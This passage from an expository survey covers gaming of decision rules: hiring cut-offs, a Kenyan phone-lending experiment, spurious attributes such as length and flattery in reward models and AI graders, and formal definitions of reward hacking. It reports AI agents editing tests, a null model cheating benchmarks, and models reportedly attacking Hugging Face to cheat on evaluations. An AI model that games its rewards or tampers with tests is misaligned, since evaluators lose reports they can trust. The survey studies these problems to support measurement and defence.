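If the added points reflect no real improvement, a cut-off of 60 admits everyone who started with 50 or more. A cut-off of 70 selects exactly the right people, because only those who started with 60 or more can reach it. But applicants who started between 60 and 70 have to spend resources on points that benefit nobody.

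If the added points are real skill, a cut-off of 60 makes no mistakes, because the ten applicants in the fifties learn enough to do the job before the company accepts them. A cut-off of 70 makes no mistakes either, since those ten can't reach it and don't try, but they stay unskilled. The two cut-offs are therefore equally accurate in this case, but 60 is better because more people end up able to do the job.

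With a cut-off of 60, the company sees ten people move from the fifties to exactly 60, whether or not they have become better at the work. It can tell whether they have improved only by watching how they do in the job or by knowing beforehand what the extra points consist of.

A company that raises the cut-off must also know how many points applicants can add to their scores. If they can add 15, a cut-off of 70 admits people who started with 55. If they can add only 5, the same cut-off excludes capable people who started between 60 and 65. No single cut-off works for everybody when some applicants can add more points than others. If half can add 20 points and the rest none, a cut-off of 70 accepts some people who started with 50 and rejects others who started with 69.

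The applicants also need to know the cut-off. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who must estimate an unpublished rule from data they can collect, such as other people's features and results. If applicants wrongly believe the cut-off is still 60, those with 60 to 69 points will see no reason to add more, and the company will reject them. An institution that has already allowed for gaming therefore has a good reason to publish its rule.

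### The burden on qualified people

Social burden is the average cost that a qualified person has to pay to be accepted:

$$B(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' : f(x') = 1} c(x, x') \;\Big|\; Y = 1\Big]$$

In the example with empty points, the burden is zero at a cut-off of 60. At a cut-off of 70, it rises to 1.25 points, because ten of the 40 capable applicants must add an average of five points and the other 30 add none.

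Góis and colleagues summarise Milli and others (2019) as showing that rules designed to withstand gaming leave the people judged worse off if the features have no effect on the target. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) describes a related finding that unequal ability to game a rule inevitably leads to unfair outcomes.

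Góis and colleagues argue that people may benefit from a stricter rule if a wrong acceptance harms them later, as when a bank approves a mortgage and the borrower loses the house. In the example, raising the cut-off to 70 saves the ten unqualified applicants as much effort as it requires of the ten capable ones between 60 and 70. Applicants as a group therefore gain if the later harm of a wrong acceptance is greater than the value of being accepted. But all of that gain goes to the people who are now turned away, and the capable applicants between 60 and 70 are still worse off.

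### Discounting features that people can change cheaply

A rule with several features can give less weight to those that are easy to change. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, do this for a score of the form $\alpha + \beta^{\top}x$. Costs grow with the square of the change, as in Miller and colleagues' example, so a person's features move from $x$ to $x + C^{-1}\beta$, where the matrix $C$ describes her costs. The designer chooses the weights that minimise

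$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - \alpha - \beta^{\top}(x + C^{-1}\beta)\big)^2\Big].$$

Ordinary regression leaves out the term $C^{-1}\beta$ and so assumes that nobody responds.

For example, suppose that a single feature equals the target exactly before anyone responds, with a variance of 1. Half of all people can't change the feature, and the other half raise it by 2 for each unit of weight it carries. With a weight of 1, half the scores rise by 2. After subtracting the average rise, every score is wrong by 1, so the mean squared error is 1, the same as if everyone got the same score. With weight $\beta$, the mean squared error is $(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$, which is smallest, at 0.29, when the weight is discounted to about 0.59.

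The damage in this example comes from differences in how much people can raise the feature. If everyone could raise it by the same amount, the designer could subtract that amount and lose no accuracy, though people would still have wasted their effort. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, adds that manipulation can even improve predictions if it is easier for the people the designer is looking for than for others.

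The designer needs to know how hard each change is and how much that difficulty varies between people. Discounting loses some accuracy if people do not respond. It also assumes that changing a feature never changes the target, so it would discount supervised practice because people can do more of it.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya use data from people's phones to decide who gets a small loan. Björkegren and colleagues mention a press report of a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule and took $30,000 in a day. To study such manipulation, they built an app that resembled a lender's and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The app recorded calls, texts and other phone use, and the researchers paid participants according to these records.

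In the first stage, the researchers measured how hard it was for people to change particular habits. Each week they randomly assigned each participant either no incentive to change or a reward for one habit, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing calls were easier than incoming ones. People at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate their habits found it about twice as easy as those at the 10th.

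The second stage offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app "guessed" that the participant was, for example, a high earner. Some participants faced a standard rule, fitted to data from weeks without rewards, and others faced a rule adjusted to account for manipulation. The researchers also randomised whether participants saw the formula, together with a calculator for trying out different habits. For income, the standard rule rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts and penalised outgoing texts. The adjusted rule cut the penalty for outgoing texts by almost three quarters and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

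The table gives the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, for all the characteristics together.

| Condition | Standard rule | Rule that allows for manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing habits | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The standard rule's error was 23% higher when the rule was disclosed than when it was kept secret (standard error 5.9 percentage points). The disclosed adjusted rule's error was 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule (standard error 4.2 percentage points). The adjustment added eight cents of error when nobody had a reason to respond.

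This is good evidence that the adjustment was in the right direction, since the responses came from real people with money at stake. But the researchers' model greatly overestimated the size of the problem, predicting an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule when the actual error was $4.64. The phone data also predicted people's characteristics poorly to begin with, explaining about 3% of the variation in income. For income alone, the adjusted rule's advantage under disclosure (19 cents) was no larger than the uncertainty in either figure.

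Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say in an online appendix that they chose the characteristics partly because the two rules differed enough on them. The average benefit may therefore be smaller for characteristics picked at random. They also test a cheaper way to learn the costs, by asking people hypothetical questions about how they would respond. According to the estimated model, using costs estimated from these answers would achieve roughly four fifths of the benefit for income but none for intelligence.

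Manipulation also occurs outside experiments. The 2020 version of the study cites a finding by Banerjee and others that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, to look poorer.

### Using only causal features

A designer who knows which features cause the target can ignore the rest. People who want a better score then have to change something that affects the target. In Kenya, this would have left almost no features to use, since calls and texts probably have little effect on income. But where good causal features exist, Góis and colleagues prove that a rule based on them can have zero error after people respond.

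A made-up bank shows how this is possible. Borrowers repay if their income plus any help from their family comes to at least 60 points. The help is worth either 0 or 10 points, and the bank can't see it. Borrowers with an income of 60 or more always repay, those below 50 never do, and those in between repay only if their family helps.

The bank sets its cut-off at 60. If everyone can raise their income by 10 points, all the borrowers who started between 50 and 60 reach the cut-off and repay. Anyone who can't reach it started below 50 and would have defaulted. The rule also works if people can add 20 points, because borrowers who started at 40 then reach 60 and repay too. But if people can add only 5 points, the bank rejects everyone who started between 50 and 55, including some whose families would have helped them repay.

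The theorem assumes that the causal features and the hidden factor completely determine the outcome. The outcome must depend on a continuous score, and raising a causal feature must never raise that score for some people and lower it for others. The hidden factor may matter only in a region that people can cross with a limited change, and they must all be willing to make that change. The effort it takes must be measured by an ordinary distance between the old and new features.

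Even when all of this is true, the bank's perfectly accurate rule burdens some borrowers who would have repaid anyway. Those between 50 and 60 whose families help them have to raise their incomes like everyone else. Góis and colleagues call the rule "overly demanding", and part of that demand is a social burden.

If chance plays a part and the hidden factor can matter at any income, the designer faces a trade-off. Ignoring education loses whatever it reveals about a borrower's family, but using it means relying on a link between education and family that people can break by changing their education to get a loan.

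Góis and colleagues measure the result by cross-entropy, a loss that is large when a rule gives a confident but wrong probability. For the best causal rule fitted to the old data, they prove that the loss after people respond is at most

$$H(U) + H(Y \mid X),$$

where $U$ is the hidden factor and $H$ measures uncertainty. No such limit exists for the best rule that uses every feature. This doesn't mean that its loss will be large, and if few people bother to change their education, it may well be the better rule. The guarantee for the causal rule can also be weak. If half of all borrowers have family help, $H(U)$ alone is about 0.69, which is the loss of a bank that gives every borrower a 50% chance of repaying.

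Góis and colleagues tested these results on synthetic data with one causal feature, one spurious feature and a binary hidden factor. As simulated people became willing to go further, the best rule gave less and less weight to the spurious feature and finally none. When people went further than the designer had expected, the causal rule still made no errors if the designer had allowed for a large enough response, while the rule with both features did worse. Another test took the observed feature from real data. These tests confirm the mathematics, but they don't show that real borrowers would or could raise their incomes as the theorem requires.

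### Learning from how people respond

Many institutions refit their rule when it stops working. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with numbers chosen to make manipulation very harmful. The standard rule's average squared error was 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people responded. Refitting to the latest data lowered the error to about 1,490, the next refit raised it to about 4,210, and it kept swinging with further refits. Each new rule made people drop the habits that the previous one had rewarded, so each refit relied on data about how people had responded to the rule it was replacing. A rule that allowed for manipulation from the start had an error of about 7.

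Bechavod and colleagues are more optimistic about refitting, because gaming can reveal which features matter. Suppose a university's records show that students do better if they had good grades at school, and also if their parents drove an expensive car to the visit day. In the extreme case, where the two are perfectly correlated, a rule based on grades, the car or any mixture of them fits the records equally well.

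Now the university publishes a rule that gives half the weight to grades and half to the car. Applicants choose the cheapest way to raise their score, which is to rent an expensive car. This doesn't improve their results at university, so every rule that gives weight to the car now overestimates those results. When the university refits to all its data, only a rule based on grades fits both the old students and the new ones. Later applicants then study harder, and their results improve.

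Bechavod and colleagues prove that in their model this process eventually finds the true effect of every feature. The designer doesn't have to know beforehand which features are causal or how hard they are to change, but must see how people turn out. This is difficult for a bank, which never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The changes must also be real, because cheating in an exam would make the exam look irrelevant to knowledge. The model assumes that changing one feature leaves the others alone and that no hidden factor is linked to the features, such as family help that education might reveal. The first applicants are harmed while the designer learns, because they buy cars that do them no good and the university misjudges them.

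*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) also has the designer publish a series of rules and learn from how people respond. It compares the designer's losses with the losses the best single rule would have produced, given that people would have responded differently to it.

Refitting works for Bechavod and colleagues but fails in the Kenyan team's simulation partly because the university in Bechavod's setup keeps its old data. In a similar simulation from 2020, Björkegren and colleagues refitted the rule to all past data instead of only the latest. The error fell from about 3,960 to 8.4 after two refits, and after a thousand it was almost as low as the error of the rule that allowed for manipulation from the start. But no amount of refitting could have produced the other benefit that Bechavod and colleagues describe, because nothing the simulated people changed affected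 the target.

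## Spurious attributes in reward models and AI graders

Job applicants and borrowers change their features to get what they want. Training can change a language model's answers in much the same way, although nobody intends an attack. If the training score rewards long or flattering answers, the model will learn to write them whether or not they are better.

### Reward models and graders

Developers can't ask people to judge every answer that a language model writes during training. Instead they collect pairs of answers to the same question, ask people which is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

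$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, people should prefer it 73% of the time, and with a 3-point lead they should prefer it 95% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score highly. A simpler method, best-of-$N$ selection, has the model write $N$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

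Developers also use language models as graders. A grader reads two answers and picks the better one, and a benchmark reports how often a system's answers win against those of a fixed competitor.

Reward models and AI graders are both meant to measure the quality of an answer. A reward model's score does this only indirectly, because it is a proxy for people's choices, which are a proxy for quality.

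### Attributes that raise the score

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. For each attribute, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each with more of the attribute. The model then rewrote the result to remove the attribute. They compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

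Four reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of the pairs on average, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. Three commercial models used as graders, all from 2025 or earlier, chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Across the five attributes, having more of the attribute correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and at −0.12 with people's choices.

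The reward models' training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A model trained on such pairs may learn to reward lists even when the content is the same.

The direction of length bias depends on the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several reward models for mathematics gave longer solutions lower scores.

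### Training as an adversary

RLHF searches for answers that get a high score, as an attacker searches a perturbation set for inputs that get the wrong label. In RLHF, the set is every answer the model could write. The search can exploit only errors that raise the score, and it can do so without any information about what the score is supposed to measure.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the score is quality plus half the amount of padding. Raising quality by $q$ costs $5q^2$ and adding $\ell$ units of padding costs $\tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2$, where cost stands for how far training has to move the model from its starting point. Training then maximises

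$$q + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell - 5q^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2,$$

which gives $q = 0.1$ and $\ell = 0.5$. The score goes up by 0.35, and 0.25 of that comes from padding. Padding has only half the weight of quality, but it accounts for 71% of the gain because it is easier to produce.

Yang and colleagues found this kind of gap in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Before RLHF, their model solved 66.9% of the problems in two familiar collections. They trained it separately against an ordinary reward model and InfoRM, an earlier design meant to filter out irrelevant information. The two reward models were about equally accurate on fixed pairs of solutions, picking the correct one 67.9% and 66.1% of the time, respectively. After training, the model solved 67.8% of the problems with the ordinary reward model but only 48.0% with InfoRM, and InfoRM's own scores did not reflect this drop.

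Many of the InfoRM-trained model's solutions broke off early or didn't give the final answer in the required format, so the 48.0% may understate how much mathematics it could still do. But the reward model had failed to penalise unfinished solutions. Its accuracy on fixed pairs, like the hiring formula's accuracy on old records, was a poor guide to what would happen once a model was optimised against it.

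Fokoué describes the problem with a causal graph in which the answer affects surface features such as length, which in turn affect the reward model's estimate but not people's true preference. The graph has no arrow from the answer to the true preference, so no answer could be better than another. A usable graph needs a second path, from the answer through content to the true preference, and the hard part is separating the two paths.

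### Length-controlled scoring and answers without content

One response is to correct the score for an attribute known to distort it. AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an automatic grader, favored longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses a regression to estimate what a system's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the competitor's. For example, if a system wins 60% of comparisons, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. If the regression attributes a factor of 1.8 in those odds to the system's longer answers, removing that factor gives odds of 0.83 to 1, or a corrected win rate of 45%.

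The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive ($p = 0.07$). Commercial models, whose answers were often shorter, generally moved up. This is consistent with the suspicion that developers of open models had been exploiting the grader's bias toward longer answers, but it doesn't prove that anyone did so on purpose.

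*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) then showed that the length correction guarantees little. Its "null model" gives the same irrelevant answer to every question, yet it won 86.5% of comparisons on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0, and scored 83.0 on a second benchmark and 9.55 out of 10 on a third. These results were top-ranked at the time and apply to the graders of 2024.

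The two studies assume different threat models. Length control deals with systems that answer the question at unnecessary length. The null model is allowed to submit any text, so correcting for length leaves most possible attacks available.

Correcting the reward model itself may do more, since that changes what the trained model learns to write. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that trained models tended to rely less on length when their reward models were better at choosing a concise good answer over a wordy bad one. This is a correlation across models, so something else about the better reward models could explain it.

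### Training pairs that change one attribute

Length control requires someone to first identify length as a spurious attribute. Three recent methods try to make reward models ignore spurious attributes that nobody has listed. They aim for something close to counterfactual invariance, where the score stays the same if only irrelevant information changes.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, assume a graph in which an answer $A$ to a question $Q$ has causal attributes $C(A)$, such as accuracy and relevance, and spurious attributes $SP(A)$, such as length and formatting. The true reward $R^*$ depends only on the question and the causal attributes:

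$$R^* \perp SP(A) \mid Q,\, C(A).$$

The paper that introduces the Crome method uses "spurious" for every attribute that doesn't itself determine quality, including symptoms of quality. Crome builds extra training pairs in four steps.

1. A language model lists the causal attributes that matter for the question.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse, changing as little else as it can. The better version gets the label "preferred".
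3. The method attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is any use there, so a difference in length or style shouldn't count.
4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on them together with the original data.

With $\Delta$ for the difference between two scores, each pair with a preferred answer contributes $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ to the loss, and each tie contributes

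$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

The main test was RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. With Google's Gemma-2-9B as the base model, average accuracy rose from 79.1% to 85.5%, and from 81.2% to 87.8% for a version that compares two answers directly. A second benchmark alters the text without changing its meaning. The direct-comparison version beat RRM, an earlier method based on extra training data, on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration, but it still lost 19.8% of its RewardBench accuracy there, compared with 21.5% for RRM.

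Srivastava and colleagues also used their reward model, Crome, for best-of-$N$ selection. With four candidates, a GPT-4 grader preferred Crome's choice 28% of the time and the ordinary reward model's 14% of the time, and the rest were ties. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45% and 22%. The lead grew because there were fewer ties, and Crome's share of the decided comparisons stayed at 67% under the stronger selection. The GPT-4 grader may itself reward style when it compares responses.

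Nobody has to list the spurious attributes, but a language model must list the causal ones, and any it omits get no pairs of their own. The ties also teach the reward model to ignore length only when both answers are off topic. Experiments have to show whether this carries over to relevant answers, because the proof assumes that spurious attributes are never effects of causal ones. Length often is an effect of completeness, since a more complete answer usually takes more words.

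### Splitting the representation

Yang and colleagues change the reward model's internal structure instead of its training pairs. In their graph, a question and answer determine two sets of hidden factors, $z^c$ (causal) and $z^{nc}$ (non-causal). Both affect the score in an ordinary reward model, and their method, CausalRM, is designed to remove the effect of $z^{nc}$.

A language model turns the question and answer into a vector, $h$. An encoder maps $h$ to two smaller vectors, $z^c$ with 128 numbers and $z^{nc}$ with 512, and only $z^c$ is used to compute the score. A second predictor learns to predict from $z^{nc}$ which answer people preferred, while the encoder is trained to make that predictor fail. A third part reconstructs $h$ from both $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$, so that the encoder can't simply discard information. Penalties also limit how much information each vector can carry.

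Given pairs of mathematical solutions, CausalRM picked the correct one 70.1% of the time on familiar datasets and 85.6% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 67.9% and 83.0% for the ordinary reward model. After RLHF with CausalRM, the model solved 74.0% of the familiar problems and 89.6% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 72.5% and 88.5% for the best competing method.

CausalRM doesn't use a list of spurious attributes, but to test it the researchers chose two, length and a stock opening phrase that they treat as a form of flattery. They grouped correct solutions by length and found that the groups' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods designed to control for length. They then added the phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and to a random 30% of all answers in the test data. The ordinary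 reward model's accuracy on familiar dialogue data fell by 11.4 points, to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points, to 70.6%.

These are good results, but it is unclear why the method should produce them. It still trains on people's preferences, so if a stock phrase helps to predict those preferences, pushing everything predictive out of $z^{nc}$ should push the phrase into $z^c$, where it can affect the score. The limit on information in $z^c$ may discourage this, but it does not distinguish causes of quality from spurious features that predict the labels equally well. The researchers hope that $z^c$ contains "causal factors", as they call them, but the method does not ensure this.

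### Recovering the question from the answer

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a good answer reveals what the question was. In their graph, the question $X$ carries an intention $W$. The answer $Y$ depends on $W$ and on an artefact $Z$, which covers features such as wordiness and is independent of the question. They assume that the two contributions add, so $Y = f(W) + g(Z)$.

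They collected 20,000 questions with four answers each and trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the question from any of its answers. The four answers share an intention but differ in style, so the stylistic differences should tend to cancel out. The size of the decoder's error, $s$, then measures how far an answer strays from its question. Adding this error to the reward model's training has the effect of changing the score to

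$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - k\,s(x,y),$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the correction.

The decoder gave the original answer a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. It did no better than chance (48.7%) at identifying which of two answers people preferred. Its error therefore reflects whether an answer stays on the question, and can only supplement human judgments.

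RewardBench results for Gemma-2-9B are available for both this method and Crome. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to each team's own ordinary reward model. The teams used different training data, so the sizes of the changes are only roughly comparable.

| RewardBench category | Crome (one-attribute pairs) | Question recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | −1.0 | −1.7 |
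| Difficult chat | +7.0 | +5.5 |
| Safety | +14.8 | −1.5 |
| Reasoning | +4.5 | +7.0 |
| Average of the four | +6.3 | +2.3 |

Question recovery raised average accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs, from 83.2% to 86.8%. Accuracy on safety fell because of the assumed graph. A refusal of a harmful request departs from the intention of the question, so the method counts it as straying. Lu and colleagues switch the correction off for the most extreme cases, about 7% of the training pairs. They also acknowledge that a false answer can score well if it stays on topic.

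As with CausalRM, the researchers chose to test length and flattery. When they compared long and short versions of the same answer, the ordinary reward model scored one length (apparently the longer) higher about 75% of the time, while the corrected model was close to even. But the assumption that $Z$ is independent of the question doesn't fit length very well, because a request for a proof calls for a longer answer than a request for a date.

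### When length is part of the quality

All these methods treat length as something a score should ignore. Suppose a nurse and a student both ask about the dose of a drug. The nurse needs one number quickly, while the student has to learn how to calculate it. Adding a paragraph of reasoning makes the answer slightly worse for the nurse and much better for the student. Adding a paragraph that only restates the number helps neither of them.

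An answer can therefore be longer because it explains something well, and whether the extra length improves it depends on the reader and on what the added words contain. A reward model that scores the longer answer higher might be responding to the explanation or to the word count. Rewarding the word count is a mistake for both the student and the nurse, while rewarding the explanation is a mistake only for the nurse.

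*Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) sorts preference data by type of reader. Overall, preferred and rejected answers were about equally long, but for some readers, such as professors of AI, the preferred answers were clearly longer. The paper suggests that this difference comes from an assumption that professors want all the details, so it is weak evidence about what real professors prefer. But if readers do differ in this way, a reward model that ignores length will be wrong about some of them.

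In one test, Lu and colleagues' reward model improves on the ordinary one only if length shouldn't count. They used each model to pick the best of eight answers and compared the picks with GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate was 40.99% with both models. Their model's picks were 3% shorter on average, though, and its length-controlled win rate was 49.9%, compared with 48.3% for the ordinary model.

### Raters who share the bias

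The raters are usually the oracle for a reward model, so their biases become part of the standard of correctness. If flattery raises both the reward model's score and the raters' scores, the model and the raters still agree. The error-region definition counts only disagreements with the oracle, so it finds no error here, even if the answer is no better.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had a version of this problem when they tried to remove the five biases. They added training pairs in which the worse answer had more of the unwanted attribute, to teach the reward model to penalise it. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the biggest gains for vagueness and jargon, but for list formatting it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The original reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, so the training moved them away from the raters. This made the reward models worse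 if the raters are right about lists. It may have made them better if people like lists because they look organised, but measuring agreement with the same people can't show that.

Spurious attributes can also influence experts' preferences. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices that more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries made between medical answers. The answers they preferred were longer on average. The clinicians also rated answers for accuracy and harmlessness, so their choices can be compared with those ratings.

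In the 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings, the clinicians rarely chose an answer they had rated as more harmful (4.0%) or less accurate (2.1%). But the chosen answer was no better on harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons and no better on accuracy in 39.0%. Most of these were ties, so the clinicians had to choose on some other basis. A group of "surface" attributes explained the choices slightly better than differences in accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 against 0.551, where 1 is a perfect fit).

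The second figure makes the clinicians' judgment look worse than it was, because the surface group includes their ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length, and a doctor has good reason to want a complete answer. The study is stronger evidence that preference and safety are different targets than that style fools experts. Long answers failed on harmlessness much more often than short ones (50% versus 23%), but long answers may have been more common in difficult cases.

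Collecting more preferences from similar raters makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove a bias they share. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the link between causal attributes and reward would hold if the raters changed, while spurious links might not. If nearly all raters like long answers, the link between length and reward will also hold, and length will look like a causal attribute.

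Detecting a shared bias requires a standard that doesn't come from the same preferences. In mathematics, Yang and colleagues could check scores against correct answers and see that the two diverged. Medicine could use patients' outcomes, but these are slow and expensive to collect, so Elhassan and colleagues used clinicians' ratings of accuracy and harm instead. Whenever a clinician preferred an answer they had rated as less accurate or more harmful, the researchers reversed the preference before ranking the models, and several of the more cautious models moved up. The reversal puts safety ahead of overall preference, but the ratings come from the same clinicians, so good writing could have raised the ratings too.

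## Deciding when an AI agent has cheated on a test

Automatic tests can check code without raters. This avoids the raters' biases, but an AI agent can sometimes interfere with the tests.

### Actions in place of altered inputs

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act over many steps, for example by running commands, editing files and searching the web. The attackers described so far submit an altered input and wait for the score. An agent repairing a program may also be able to read the tests that will score its repair, edit them, or find a published solution. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that being able to run code lets agents solve tasks in many new ways that the tasks' designers didn't intend.

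For an agent, a list of permitted actions therefore replaces the perturbation set. The list depends on the test environment, such as which files the agent can change and whether it has internet access, and it can be longer than the evaluators think. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests.

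So far, "permitted" has meant whatever a person can do, honestly or not. Evaluators of agents also set rules, which may forbid actions that the environment permits. For instance, an agent may be able to edit the tests even though its instructions forbid this.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't want. Two formal definitions treat the score as a proxy for a true reward. Both apply to policies, which are rules for choosing actions. $J(\pi)$ is the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns.

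Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if the set of available policies contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three, so the true reward is the number of clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must follow a fixed plan. Any plan that scores higher on this proxy cleans at least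 one more of the counted rooms, so the true reward can't fall even if the robot stops cleaning the kitchen.

This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans all three rooms with probability 75% and otherwise does nothing. On average it scores 1.5 on the proxy and 2.25 on the true reward. If it switches to always cleaning the attic and bedroom, it scores 2 on both, which raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. With a finite list of policies, less trivial unhackable proxies exist. Whether a proxy is hackable therefore depends on the available policies, much as a feature's robustness depends on the perturbation set.

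Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts any disagreement between the two rewards, even when the proxy undervalues excellent behaviour that training would probably never find. A hackable proxy may also never be hacked in practice.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the optimised policy with ordinary behaviour, which they represent by a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse than the base policy:

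$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

To compare the definitions, suppose that an ordinary robot decides independently whether to clean each room, with the same chance for each. Both proxies then correlate with the number of clean rooms (0.58 for the attic alone and 0.82 for the attic and bedroom). The table shows the worst result a robot can produce while getting the top proxy score. The chances are invented.

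| Proxy counts | Ordinary robot's chance of cleaning each room | Rooms cleaned by ordinary robot | Rooms cleaned by optimised robot | Hackable by Skalse's definition (fixed plans) | Hackable by Laidlaw's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 25% | 0.75 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Attic | 50% | 1.5 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Attic and bedroom | 50% | 1.5 | 2 | No | No |
| Attic and bedroom | 75% | 2.25 | 2 | No | Yes |

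By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the attic proxy is acceptable for replacing a lazy robot but not a fairly diligent one. The last row may seem to conflict with *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which describes their definition as the less strict of the two. This is because the ordinary robot acts at random, while the Skalse column considers only fixed plans. If both definitions cover the same robots, a proxy that is hackable by Laidlaw's is also hackable by Skalse's, unless the ordinary robot already gets the top proxy score.

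Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their definition in a traffic simulator, where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward was the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. Cars trained only to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward was about 25 times worse than under normal driving.

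They prove that an optimised policy can't do much harm if it stays close to the base policy:

$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the correlation under the base policy, each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under that policy, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies behave. Take the attic proxy and the ordinary robot, which has a 50% chance of cleaning each room. A new robot that always cleans the attic, but still has a 50% chance of cleaning each of the other rooms, has a $\chi^2$ of 1. The formula guarantees that it cleans at least 0.28 more rooms on average than the ordinary robot, and it cleans 0.5 more. For a robot that cleans only the attic, $\chi^2$ is 7 and the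 formula no longer guarantees an improvement.

Both definitions assume that someone knows the true reward, which is the oracle problem again. They also describe policies rather than single attempts, so an evaluator with a record of one run still has to decide whether the agent cheated.

### Tests that contradict the task

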